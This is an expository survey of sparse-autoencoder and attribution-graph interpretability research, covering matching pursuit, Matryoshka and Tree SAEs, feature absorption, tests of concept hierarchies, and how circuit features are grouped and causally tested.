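Suppose the activation is again (2, 1, 0), and the dictionary contains "punctuation" (1, 0, 0), "comma" (0, 1, 0) and "semicolon" (0, 0.6, 0.8). The last two directions are similar because the marks have similar uses. The features' dot products with the activation are 2, 1 and 0.6, so an ordinary encoder needs a threshold between 0.6 and 1 to keep only "semicolon" inactive. Matching pursuit first selects "punctuation" and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 1, 0). It then selects "comma", which leaves nothing for "semicolon" to explain. The dictionary can therefore contain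 similar siblings without activating them together.

After each step, the residual is at right angles to the feature just chosen. Costa and colleagues found that it was usually nearly at right angles to the features chosen earlier too, though this isn't guaranteed. The error can't increase from one step to the next, so users can add features after training to get a closer reconstruction. SAEs that keep a fixed number of features often get worse if users change that number.

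One experiment tested whether the designs could recover 20 known concepts from artificial activations. Eleven were top-level concepts, and three of these were parents with three children each. The ordinary SAEs absorbed parents into children. Matryoshka SAEs sometimes avoided this, but they made siblings' directions point partly away from each other. MP-SAE recovered every concept when siblings were uncorrelated or had a correlation of 0.3. At 0.6 it recovered only part of the structure, and at 0.9 every design did badly.

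This comparison probably favours MP-SAE. The researchers trained the other SAEs to use an average of 1.36 features per input, the true number, but let MP-SAE keep adding features until it had reconstructed almost all of the input. Merging features to use fewer of them would therefore have helped MP-SAE less. Matching pursuit doesn't rule out absorption. If the dictionary contained a comma feature pointing along (2, 1, 0), the procedure would choose it first, because its match of about 2.24 is larger than the 2 for "punctuation", and would finish in one step.

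The evidence from real networks is mostly about images. On four vision models, including CLIP and DINOv2, MP-SAE explained more of the variance than the other SAEs with the same number of active features. It also found more features that respond to both an image and its caption. The preliminary tests on language used a four-layer model trained on children's stories, and measured reconstruction and feature similarity rather than absorption. Costa and colleagues warn that MP-SAE may work poorly for concepts without a hierarchy, and they don't present it as a generally better design.

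Choosing features in sequence is also slow. Each step compares the residual with the whole dictionary, so a straightforward version with 32 steps does about 32 times the encoding work of a single-pass SAE.

### Keeping features from one training run to the next

Hierarchical training doesn't guarantee that two runs will produce the same general features, so a researcher who has studied a general feature in one SAE may be unable to find it in a new one.

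In *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Martin-Linares and Ling (2026) tried to build a core of features that remain useful through repeated training. They started with an existing Matryoshka SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They scored each feature in its innermost level by multiplying the feature's value by how strongly a small change along its direction would affect the model's next-token loss. This score measures a feature's importance to the language model, whereas ordinary SAE training measures only its importance for reconstruction.

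The researchers kept, as a core, the smallest set of features that accounted for 90% of the total score. They copied these features' encoder directions into a new SAE, froze them, and trained everything else from scratch. Then they scored the features again and chose a new core. After seven rounds, 197 features had appeared in both of the last two cores. SAEs trained around these 197 features outperformed ordinary Matryoshka SAEs on several SAEBench measures, and the same core worked at different limits on the number of active features.

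This makes features reusable, but it doesn't show that independent training runs would find the same ones, because the researchers froze the encoder directions. Surviving another round shows only that a direction was still useful after the rest of the SAE had changed. The core is also only 0.3% of a dictionary of about 65,000 features. In the main version, core features don't count towards the limit on active features, so part of the improvement may come from having more features available at once.

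A probe trained directly on the activations is a simpler alternative to an SAE. Martin-Linares and Ling note that in SAEBench's comparisons, such probes often match or outperform SAE features when labelled examples are available. Hierarchical dictionaries are therefore most useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label.

### Correcting a classifier at either level

Some classifiers use a hierarchy of concepts to make their decisions, so a user can correct a concept and see whether the answer changes. In *Digging Deeper*, Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) built one that identifies recipes from computer-generated pictures of kitchens. They labelled the training pictures only with broad concepts, such as "contains fruit". A hierarchical SAE modelled on Muchane and colleagues' design then split these into sub-concepts, such as "apple", and finer ones, such as "red apple".

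The researchers trained the final classifier to predict concepts at every level. If a user tells it that a picture contains a red apple, the classifier can also update its predictions for "apple" and "fruit", and then recalculate the recipe. The kind of apple matters because some recipes in the data use only certain kinds.

The classifier identified 58% of recipes correctly, compared with 57% for a version with only one level of sub-concepts and 63% for a network with no readable concepts. The discovered concepts scored an average of 0.80 for ingredients and 0.79 for their varieties, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect predictions give 1. These averages cover only discovered concepts that matched one on a prepared list, so they don't show how many of the others made sense.

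Correcting the discovered concepts usually improved accuracy across the five datasets that Hill and colleagues tested. But some corrections had no effect, and others made the classifier worse, particularly on the kitchen pictures. The researchers suspect that errors or biases in the automatically generated labels are to blame. If the classifier learned "red apple" from pictures of mostly red apples but also some red peppers, a user who accurately corrects "red apple" would be changing something slightly different from what the name suggests.

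## How can one tell whether one feature is really the parent of another?

An SAE's dictionary may contain a feature labelled "fruit" and another labelled "apple", but people choose the labels, and the link between the features may come from the SAE's design. Researchers therefore need a separate test of whether one feature is a special case of the other. They usually compare when the two features are active.

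### Activation coverage

Activation coverage puts a number on the inclusion test, in which the general concept should be present whenever the specific one is. For a possible parent p and child c, it is

coverage(p, c) = (inputs on which both p and c are active) / (inputs on which c is active)

If "apple" is active on 50 inputs and "fruit" is active on 48 of them, the coverage is 0.96. "Fruit" may also be active on thousands of other inputs, as one would expect of a general feature, without affecting the coverage. Researchers choose a threshold, such as 0.9, and treat every pair above it as parent and child.

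*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) reports pairs that pass this test although their meanings are unrelated. One feature in an SAE for GPT-2 Small is active on 20% of tokens, and the researchers could find no meaning in the tokens that activate it. Its direction is close to the one along which the model's activations vary most. Many specific, readable features are active only when this one is, so it passes as their parent. Choosing another dictionary is unlikely to help, because *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports that features of this kind persist when the dictionary size or the number of active features changes.

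The other example is a feature with a clear meaning, which responds mainly to words about time, such as "today", "morning" and the days of the week. Coverage correctly gives it children that respond to narrower kinds of time expression, but also gives it a child that responds to "Republican" and "Democrat". This happens because the "time" feature is weakly active on those words, and the formula counts any activation above zero. Counting only strong activations would exclude this pair, but it could also exclude a real parent that activates weakly because a child has taken over part of its content.

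Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, measured how much the parent's breadth matters. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, they paired features with the narrowest other feature active on at least 70% of the same tokens. They then wrote descriptions of both features and checked how well each description fitted held-out tokens from the other feature.

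| Share of all tokens on which the wider feature is active | Pairs tested | Pairs that were general and specific in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 40 | 70% |
| 1–10% | 37 | 32% |
| Over 10% | 37 | 3% |

None of the control pairs passed, so narrow parents such as "news media", which covers features for Reuters and CNN, are fairly trustworthy. But 87% of the child features had a wider parent. A coverage score means little without the parent's own activation rate.

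The score also depends on how many features the SAE uses at a time. For the first-letter concepts in the same study, the chance that the parent was active when the child was active rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then 0.99 across SAEs with progressively more active features. In the SAE that scored 0.99, the parent was so broad that it also covered unrelated concepts.

### Do both features point towards the child's concept?

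Cao and colleagues add a second requirement, the reconstruction condition. When "apple" is present, the "fruit" feature should supply part of what the network represents about apples, and the "apple" feature should supply more of it. They score a pair by

S(p, c) = min(d\* · d_c, d\* · d_p),

where d_p and d_c are the decoder directions of the parent and child, and d\* is the direction of the child's concept in the network's activations. All three have length 1. The minimum ensures that a well-aligned child can't make up for an irrelevant parent.

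Suppose the concept "Monday" has the direction (0.8, 0.6), the "time" feature points along (1, 0) and the "Monday" feature points along (0, 1). The parent's score is 0.8 and the child's is 0.6, so S is 0.6. The child feature represents only what distinguishes Monday from other times, so we can't use its direction for the whole concept. If we did, the parent's score would be zero.

The researchers estimate d\* with a probe trained to separate tokens that activate the child from all other tokens. They considered using the child's encoder direction instead, which would avoid training a probe for every feature. But they show that training pushes the encoder direction to nearly a right angle with the parent's decoder, even for a real pair, so it can't distinguish real parents from false ones.

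The new condition exposes both of the false parents. The feature active on 20% of tokens has a low match with the concepts of its ten best-covered children, and the "time" feature has a much lower match with the political concept than with the two temporal ones. (The probe learns whatever activates the child feature, so d\* is only as meaningful as that feature.)

Alignment is not enough either. In the case of "Monday", a feature for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matches the probe slightly better than the "time" feature does. Coverage is meant to exclude such cases by requiring a parent to include all of the child's occurrences.

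Meeting both conditions doesn't establish which feature is more general. Two near-duplicate features that respond to the same tokens and point in similar directions would each qualify as the other's parent. One can detect such cases by comparing how often each feature is active or by applying the coverage formula in both directions.

### Building the conditions into training

Cao and colleagues also designed an SAE, the Tree SAE, whose training encourages features to meet both conditions. It arranges the features in two or four layers and assigns each feature either a parent in an earlier layer or no parent at all. (These are layers of the dictionary, unrelated to the layers of the language model.)

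A gate enforces coverage. If f_c is the value that the encoder computes for a child, its final value is

f_c\* = f_c if the parent's final value is above zero, and 0 otherwise.

Every assigned pair therefore has perfect coverage, whatever the features mean.

The training loss encourages both the parent and the child to contribute to the reconstruction. It is a Matryoshka loss with the tree's layers as the cut-offs, so if only the child represented the concept, the error at the first layer would be large.

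That error would be smallest if the parent had the same direction as the child's concept. Cao and colleagues' proof allows the parent to learn the child's concept in this way. A parent with several different children can't match them all, but its direction may be skewed towards that of the most common child, which is the hedging problem again.

A fixed tree would waste features, because a child whose parent is rarely active is rarely trained. The Tree SAE therefore moves inactive children to new parents during training, initially every 3,000 steps. It adds up the loss on the inputs that activate each parent and tries to give every child a large share of its parent's total. To do this, it assigns each child in turn to the parent that would then have the highest total per child. If three parents have totals of 12, 6 and 2, and there are four children to assign, the first parent gets three children,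 the second gets one and the third gets none, so each child's share is at least 4. In one four-layer SAE, moving children this way reduced inactive features in the third layer from 8% to almost none.

A child is assigned to a parent because there is error left to explain, not because of what either feature means. Training then has to turn the child into a suitable special case of the parent.

To compare designs, the researchers trained SAEs with about 24,000 features on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. They sampled 100 possible parents from each SAE and selected children for them, using either the Tree SAE's assignments or masked cosine similarity, a measure related to coverage. A pair passed if the parent and child were both among the five features that best matched the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more passing pairs than ordinary, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs at every sparsity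 level tested, and the Tree SAE's own assignments did slightly better than masked cosine similarity.

This test favours the Tree SAE, since its training loss promotes the alignment that the test measures. But on other measures, the Tree SAE had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed activations better. Children of the same parent were active together less than 3% of the time, so they weren't copies of one another. The matching-pursuit SAE, which had recovered artificial hierarchies so well, reconstructed activations best but had more absorption than an ordinary SAE.

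Some assigned pairs in Tree SAEs still fail the reconstruction condition, and Tree SAEs have more inactive features than the other designs despite the reassignments. The false children of the "time" feature and of the feature active on 20% of tokens also came from Tree SAEs, so a coverage search is unreliable even in a dictionary trained this way.

### Judges and random families

Another way to check a pair is to ask a language model whether the two features look like a general concept and a special case. *From Atoms to Trees* (Luo, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) did this for four SAEs of increasing size that were trained together. The parent of each feature in a larger SAE is the most similar feature in the next smaller one, and the loss encourages a parent's contribution to equal the sum of its children's. The language model accepted more of these pairs than of pairs matched after training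 from independently trained SAEs.

The judge saw only examples that strongly activated each feature, so its judgments couldn't show whether the parent was active when the child was. Luo and colleagues measured that separately, along with how often a child is active when its parent is. They also predicted that a parent would be active exactly when at least one child was, and counted the errors. Their measure of disagreement was 21.3 for the full design and 29.7 without the loss that ties parents to children. They acknowledge that a child can still be active without its parent.

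A hierarchy score also needs to be compared with scores for random groupings. In the *HiPACE* study of noun families in Pythia-160m, Zhang and colleagues replaced each family's real children with children from other families and repeated their analysis 500 times. None of the random versions matched the main correlations in the real families. A different statistic from layer 11, which might otherwise have looked like evidence of a hierarchy, failed the same test because random families often produced equally strong results (p = 0.108).

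In that study, adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations made the model favour the category's name, and adding a child direction had the same median effect. The directions evidently affect the model's output, but the experiment doesn't show which one is more general.

### Seven requirements for a hierarchy

Each of these tests covers part of what people mean by a hierarchy. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) gives a fuller list, based on research on taxonomies and SAEs.

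| Requirement | What the score measures |
|---|---|
| Each feature is interpretable | How similar the images that activate it are |
| A child is more specific than its parent | Whether the child's images are more alike than the parent's |
| Siblings are related | How similar the images for different children are |
| An active child implies an active parent | Activation coverage |
| The parent is at least as strong as the child | How often this holds when both are active |
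| A parent usually appears in a more specific form | How often at least one child is active when the parent is |
| Parent and children grow stronger together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child |

The first two scores use the same quantity. For a feature with activation aᵢ on image i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is

s(f) = Σ aᵢaⱼ sim(i, j) / Σ aᵢaⱼ,

where both sums run over pairs of images, and sim(i, j) is the cosine similarity of the two images' embeddings. Images of tennis rackets resemble one another more than images of sport in general, so "tennis racket" should have a higher s than "sport". A parent-child pair gets 1 if s is lower for the parent than for the child, and 0 otherwise.

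A feature with no consistent meaning also has a low s, because it responds to unrelated images. It would fail the comparison as a child, but as a parent it would look highly abstract and pass. The score for a pair is therefore useful only if both features are interpretable.

The last four requirements concern activations on individual inputs. Suppose a parent feature, "tennis", has two children, "racket" and "serve", with these values on ten images:

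| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tennis | 9 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Racket | 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serve | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

- Coverage: "racket" is active on four images and "tennis" on three of those, which gives 0.75. For "serve" it is 3/3 = 1. The average is 0.88.
- Parent at least as strong: "tennis" and "racket" are both active on images 1, 2 and 4, and "tennis" is at least as strong on two of them. The result for "serve" is also two out of three, so the average is 0.67.
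- Presence of a child: "tennis" is active on seven images, and a child is active on five of those, which gives 5/7 = 0.71.
- Correlation: on the six images with an active child, the parent's values are 9, 7, 6, 4, 3 and 0, and the strongest child's are 2, 4, 3, 5, 8 and 9. The correlation of their ranks is −0.94.

The parent nearly always activates more weakly as its children activate more strongly, even though the coverage looks fairly good. Even without image 6, on which the parent is inactive, the correlation is −0.90.

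### Six kinds of SAE compared

Grandien and colleagues applied these scores to SAEs trained on representations of web images from a large captioned dataset. The representations came from three models: CLIP, which learns to match images to captions; DINOv2, which learns from images alone; and Gemma 4 E2B, a language model that also accepts images. Each SAE had about 6,100 features, and the evaluation kept the 64 strongest for each input.

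The comparison covered an ordinary SAE, a matching-pursuit SAE, the hierarchical SAE that Muchane and colleagues designed, two Matryoshka SAEs, and EWG-SAE, which divides its features into groups with different sparsity penalties. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries, while the other nests limits on the number of active features, so that the 64 strongest features must reconstruct the input, then the 128 strongest, and so on up to the full dictionary.

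Only the hierarchical SAE comes with explicit parents and children. For the others, the researchers drew an arrow from one feature to another if the first was active for at least 90% of the second's total activation. They removed features with very many children, which are often always active and meaningless, and families with fewer than five descendants. They also removed direct links from grandparents to grandchildren, which the intermediate feature makes redundant. The results for CLIP were:

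| SAE | Features in the hierarchy | Features at the third level or deeper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2,120 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity limits | 3,341 | 1,147 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 0 |
| Hierarchical | 6,137 | 0 |

So most of the hierarchies are about two levels deep. The exception is the Matryoshka SAE with nested activity limits, which has a "birds" feature with a "chickens" feature below it, and features for roosters, hens and eggs below that. But even in this SAE, features become clearly more specific only from the first level to the second, and differ little in specificity further down. About 1,700 of its features were active on largely the same images as a sibling, so part of the extra depth may come from near-duplicates.

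The ordinary SAE did well on the scores that ignore individual activations. Its child features were mostly more specific than their parents, and siblings were similar to each other. But children often activated more strongly than their parents, and parents often activated without any of their children. Both Matryoshka designs generally improved the activation scores, although the version with nested dictionaries learned mostly abstract features, with no reliable difference between parents and children. EWG-SAE was no better than the ordinary SAE.

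The hierarchical SAE had the opposite problem. Its architecture keeps parents and children active together, but its children were almost never more specific than their parents according to the image-similarity score. For example, one parent responds to kitchens and living rooms, while the images that most strongly activate one of its children have no recognisable theme. The low score therefore reflects children with no clear meaning more than children that are broader than their parents. The test also used images, whereas Muchane and colleagues developed the design on text, where some of its sub-features had clear meanings.

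### When a strong child weakens its parent

In every design with a hierarchy to test, many families had a negative correlation between the parent and its strongest child. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in which the parent stays active but weakens as the child gets stronger. In ordinary, or hard, absorption, the parent becomes inactive. The average correlation was still above zero for every design, so soft absorption is common but not the rule.

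The encoder that explains hard absorption can also produce soft absorption. Suppose an activation contains the parent concept at strength 1 and the child concept at strength s, and the parent's encoder subtracts δ times the child's strength, so the parent feature has the value 1 − δs. With δ = 0.3, its value is 0.7 when s is 1 and 0.4 when s is 2. When s reaches about 3.3, the parent feature becomes inactive and soft absorption becomes hard absorption. Until then, the reconstruction can remain exact, as it can with hard absorption.

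The weakened parent would mislead users, and measuring coverage wouldn't reveal this. If a user ranked images by the strength of "tennis", the clearest pictures of a serve would appear near the bottom, even though the feature is active on all of them.

However, a negative correlation doesn't prove that the SAE is at fault. A close-up of an egg may give strong evidence of an egg but only weak evidence of a chicken, so the "egg" feature could reasonably be stronger than its parent. Grandien and colleagues therefore apply this requirement on average rather than to every image. Determining whether the SAE is at fault would require an independent measure, such as a probe, of how strongly the network represents the parent concept.

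### Which pairs enter the test?

The rule for drawing arrows affects every later score. In the tennis example, "racket" has a total activation of 2 + 4 + 5 + 9 = 20, but only 11 of that (55%) falls on images where "tennis" is active, so the 90% rule would remove it. Removing this absorbed child improves the coverage score, because the remaining pair, "tennis" and "serve", has perfect coverage. However, a child now accompanies the parent on only 3 of 7 images instead of 5.

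High coverage in these graphs therefore results largely from how the researchers built them. Changing the threshold altered the size of the graphs and some of the scores, but how the designs compared with one another changed little. Changing the measure had a larger effect on the matching-pursuit SAE. It had no hierarchy under the original measure and one of about 500 features under masked cosine similarity, but the parent was active for only 12% of the child's occurrences, and only 3% of children were more specific than their parents.

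The scores also use image embeddings in place of human judgment. As a check, Grandien and colleagues applied the specificity score to ImageNet, a collection of labelled images with a known hierarchy of classes. The child class scored as more specific than its parent in 94% of pairs. That supports the score for clean categories, but the features in a dictionary are often messier. In CLIP, a "pool" feature has children for swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from captions, and the shared word apparently brought the images together. The hierarchy may describe CLIP correctly even though a taxonomy of activities wouldn't group billiards with swimming.

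Concepts that people define as nested can also lack nested features. Zhang, Lin and colleagues took pairs of concepts that are nested by definition, such as "starts with st" within "starts with s", and word lists such as weekdays within time. For each concept they found the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens. The child's feature lay within the parent's in only 0.8% of 58,104 comparisons across 36 SAEs. In 39% the two concepts shared one feature, and in 29% they had separate features that weren't nested.

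Words beginning with "tw" show how this happens. In one SAE, single-letter features respond to a letter near the start of a word, not only at the start, so "tw" words activate the features for both T and W. The method places "tw" under W because W's feature is the narrower of the two. The same study found that features which absorb a letter's content are almost never special cases of the letter's feature. One feature that absorbs many S words detects "st" anywhere, including in "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. It overlaps with the S feature but isn't its child, so a tree can't represent the relation correctly, but a graph that allows overlaps could.

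## Does a circuit keep its behaviour when its features are grouped?

Two features can do the same job in a circuit even if neither is a special case of the other. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a small language model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Three features were active on "Digital", and they responded to the word in different cases and contexts. Only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, and all three features strengthened the same later features. The researchers therefore merged them into a supernode, a group of features shown as one labelled node in a diagram.

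A group of features is a reliable summary of its members only if they affect the rest of the network in the same way, as with merged states in a Markov chain.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

The first step is to build a replacement model, a copy of the language model that keeps the attention layers but replaces the MLP neurons with learned features. Ameisen and colleagues get these features from a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They train the transcoder so that the combined contributions match the real MLP outputs while few features are active.

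The replacement model copies the original imperfectly. With 10 million features, the replacement for an 18-layer research model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with high confidence, so it was harder than ordinary text. The normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose transcoder had 30 million features.

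To study a single prompt, the researchers add an error node at each layer and position of the copy to supply whatever the features failed to reconstruct. They also fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale activations between layers. The corrected copy then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

With these parts fixed, each feature's input is the sum of the edges into it. The edge from one feature to another is the first feature's value times the weight between them. If a "Dallas" feature has the value 4 and its weight to a "Texas" feature is 0.5, the edge is 2. If a "state" feature and an error node each add 1, the total input is 4, so half of it comes from "Dallas" and the quarter from the error node is unexplained. Error nodes have no inputs, so nobody can trace that quarter further back.

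Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale the absolute weights of the edges entering each node so that they add up to 1, which makes each weight a share of the node's input. A node's influence along a path is the product of the shares along that path. If the output gets 70% of its input from "Austin" features, and these get 50% of theirs from "Texas" features, the influence of "Texas" along this path is 0.35. The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the total influence. This typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold and edges about 500-fold.

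### What each step leaves out of the Dallas graph

Anyone can make such graphs for open models with the library from Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Birardi and Paulo's *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (2026) reports 1,182 features above its influence cut-off for the Dallas sentence in Gemma 2 2B. A hand-made diagram for the same sentence on Neuronpedia has 21 features in five groups. Lindsey and colleagues also grouped features by hand for the Claude circuit described earlier, and gave the label "say a capital" to the group that makes the model more likely to name a capital city.

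The graph leaves out some detail even before its features are grouped. Because the attention patterns are fixed, it shows that information moved from "Dallas" to a later word but not why. This can hide the most important step. For example, Claude answered "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph linked this answer to a feature for text following "(b)" but didn't show how the model had recognised 1945 as the right year. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of attention patterns to the graphs.

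Cross-layer features can also make a process with many steps look shorter than it is. For "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained separately on each layer gave a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in layer 1. It also left out a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthened one another. If the original model contains that chain, the cross-layer graph is wrong about how the model reaches "Denmark".

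The graph leaves out inactive features, although a feature's inactivity can be part of the explanation. The names of well-known people suppress Claude's "can't answer" features, so explaining an invented answer may require finding out why those features were off. Pruning then removes weaker features, which can make two circuits look less alike than they are. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features in the groups that the three circuits shared, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three pruned graphs.

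Grouping then hides the differences between members. In a graph for a sentence about Michael Jordan, one member of the group for his name responded more strongly to the word "synergy". The researchers kept it because it was relevant to that prompt. The published diagrams also leave out parts that are necessary but uninteresting, such as features that recognise a sum as a mathematical problem. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure how much of the model's behaviour these final diagrams explain.

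### How much of the computation does a graph account for?

Two scores measure how much of a graph consists of features rather than error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that researchers can trace back to the words of the prompt. The completeness score gives credit for partial explanations. It averages the share of each node's direct input that is explained, with more weight on influential nodes.

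Suppose the output gets 70% of its input from one feature and 30% from error nodes, and the feature gets 60% from the prompt and 40% from error nodes. The replacement score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, while completeness is between 0.6 and 0.7. Longer chains therefore tend to lower the replacement score more than completeness. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, a graph made with a cross-layer transcoder scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. A graph made with separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 and 0.37.

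Nodes removed by pruning count as errors. For another acronym, completeness fell from 0.87 in a graph with 236 nodes to 0.70 with 55 nodes and 0.58 with 27. The 21 features in the Dallas diagram on Neuronpedia have a completeness score of 0.70 and a replacement score of 0.30, so most of the influence from the prompt to the answer bypasses the five groups at some point.

These scores describe the corrected copy, which could reach the right output in a different way from the original. Ameisen and colleagues therefore switched off features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence shown in the graph. The rank correlation was 0.72 over 20 prompts. In a broader test, they disturbed the copy and the original in the same way. The resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later but diverged increasingly in later layers, so a short chain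 of features is more trustworthy than a long one.

The method fails on some prompts. When someone disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, error nodes made up almost the whole graph for that text, so Lindsey and colleagues couldn't trace why Claude refused. They estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Similar features with different effects

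Ameisen and colleagues generally want the features in a group to strengthen one another and to push later features in the same direction. A group shouldn't mix features with opposing effects, like the two "Texas" units described earlier.

A subtler mistake is to put "Texas" and "say Texas" in one group. A "Texas" feature represents the state and helps the model find its capital, while a "say Texas" feature raises the score of "Texas" as the next word, which competes with "Austin". Suppose strengthening the "Texas" feature raises the score of "Austin" by 3, and strengthening the "say Texas" feature raises the score of "Texas" by 4. Someone who strengthened the combined group would expect "Austin" to become more likely, but the score of "Texas" would rise by 1 more than the score of "Austin".

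This competition occurs in real models. On the Dallas question, Llama 3.1 8B gave "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. When Arora and colleagues switched off a group labelled "capital city first token", the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%.

A single prompt may not be enough to tell whether a feature detects a word or promotes one. One of Birardi and Paulo's features was most active on "is" in the Dallas sentence, so it could have been a detector for that word. In other sentences it was active on several function words, and by far the most strongly on "the" just before "capital". They concluded that it promotes "capital" and labelled it "Say (capital)".

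### Three ways to automate the grouping

Labelling one graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours. Probe prompting, which Birardi and Paulo first described in November 2025, replaces hand labelling with fixed rules. A language model writes four or five short sentences about the concepts in the original prompt, and a program records where in those sentences each feature is most active.

A feature that always peaks on the same content word counts as a detector for that word. A feature from layer 7 onwards that peaks on function words is a "say" feature, named after a nearby content word. Features with widely spread activity represent relations, and most of the rest represent broader concepts. Features with the same role and name form a group. For the Dallas sentence, these rules sorted 458 features into eight groups, including separate groups for "Texas" and "Say (Texas)". Completeness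 was 0.83 and replacement was 0.53. Both were higher than for the hand-made diagram, but the grouping used over twenty times as many features.

ADAG, from April 2026, groups neurons by what they do in the circuit. Each neuron gets an attribution profile made up of two lists. One records how much each input word contributes to the neuron's activation, and the other records how much the neuron contributes to each likely next word. ADAG measures how similar two neurons are on each list, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean of the two results.

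The harmonic mean is high only if both similarities are high. If two neurons have an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. If their outputs are opposed, the harmonic mean is set to zero. A standard clustering method then divides the neurons into as many groups as the researchers choose.

With 64 groups on the state-capital questions, almost no pairs of neurons within a group had opposite effects on every next word considered. Two neurons in a group could still have opposite effects on a single word, such as "Austin". The groups also weren't sharply separated, with a silhouette score of 0.19, where 1 means compact, distinct groups and 0 means overlapping ones. A variant of the method scored 0.27, but 5.2% of its pairs had opposite effects on every word considered.

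In August 2026, Patel and colleagues took the simplest approach and used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to group the features. The model first describes each feature, based on five texts that activate the feature and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, assigns the rest in batches, and finally merges or drops groups. This costs about 5 cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. The model isn't given the features' layers, their positions in the prompt or the edges between them.

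Patel and colleagues compared these groups with human ones on 15 graphs that people had already annotated. A language model read a description of a group and had to pick which one of ten features belonged to the group. It succeeded 83% of the time for automatic groups made from the 100 most influential features, 67% for human groups and 22% for random ones. On a similar test with texts instead of features, automatic and human groups both scored about 82%. These tests show that a group has a recognisable theme, but not whether its members act together. On arithmetic, where features differ in details such as the last digit of a sum, the labels were too coarse to show the known circuit.

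### Does changing a group have the effect its label predicts?

A causal test changes the whole group inside the original model and checks whether the result matches the group's label. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their groups and labels before running such tests, so they couldn't adjust the labels to fit the results. The part of the answer that changed matched the label each time. Inhibiting the "Dallas" group made Claude name other state capitals, while inhibiting "say a capital" made it give words that aren't capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" almost unchanged.

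The procedure in these experiments guarantees some of the results. It fixes the MLP outputs up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects on features before that layer have to match the graph. Effects on later features and on the answer are more informative. The size of an effect is harder to interpret, because researchers often have to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the answer, and Ameisen and colleagues usually chose the layer at which an intervention had the largest effect.

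Even a correct prediction is weak evidence if changing other features would have had the same effect. Birardi and Paulo tested this by swapping entities in Gemma. On a question about one state's capital, they suppressed the feature groups labelled for that state and strengthened those for another, then checked whether the model named the second state's capital. As one control, they did the same with random features, matching the number in each layer. At the default settings, changing the labelled groups removed the original capital from the output in 93% of cases, and changing random features removed it in 83%. In a similar task about books and authors, random features removed the original answer more often than the labelled groups did (88% of cases against 64%). Removing the original answer is therefore poor evidence for a label, since almost any large disturbance can do it.

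Producing the right new answer is much harder. A second control used the most influential features, regardless of label, adding features until their total influence matched that of the labelled groups.

| Task | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of the book with a character | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
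| Founder of the company behind a product | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The comparison favours the labelled groups because they had more attempts. For each pair of states, the researchers tried seven combinations of the city, state and capital groups and kept the best, but they tried only three random draws of features and one set of influential features. They could also adjust the strength of the intervention in all three methods. With the state and capital groups at a fixed strength for every pair, the success rate falls from 72.8% to 43.6%. That is still far above either control, including the 4.6% that the paper reports elsewhere for random features at a fixed strength. The 4.6% is hard to reconcile with the 0.7% in the table, which should be at least as high because it takes the best of several attempts.

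The random control sets have as many features as the labelled groups but may not have the same influence, while the influential control sets match the groups' influence with far fewer features. Influence is also unsigned, so strengthening influential features may strengthen some that suppress the desired answer.

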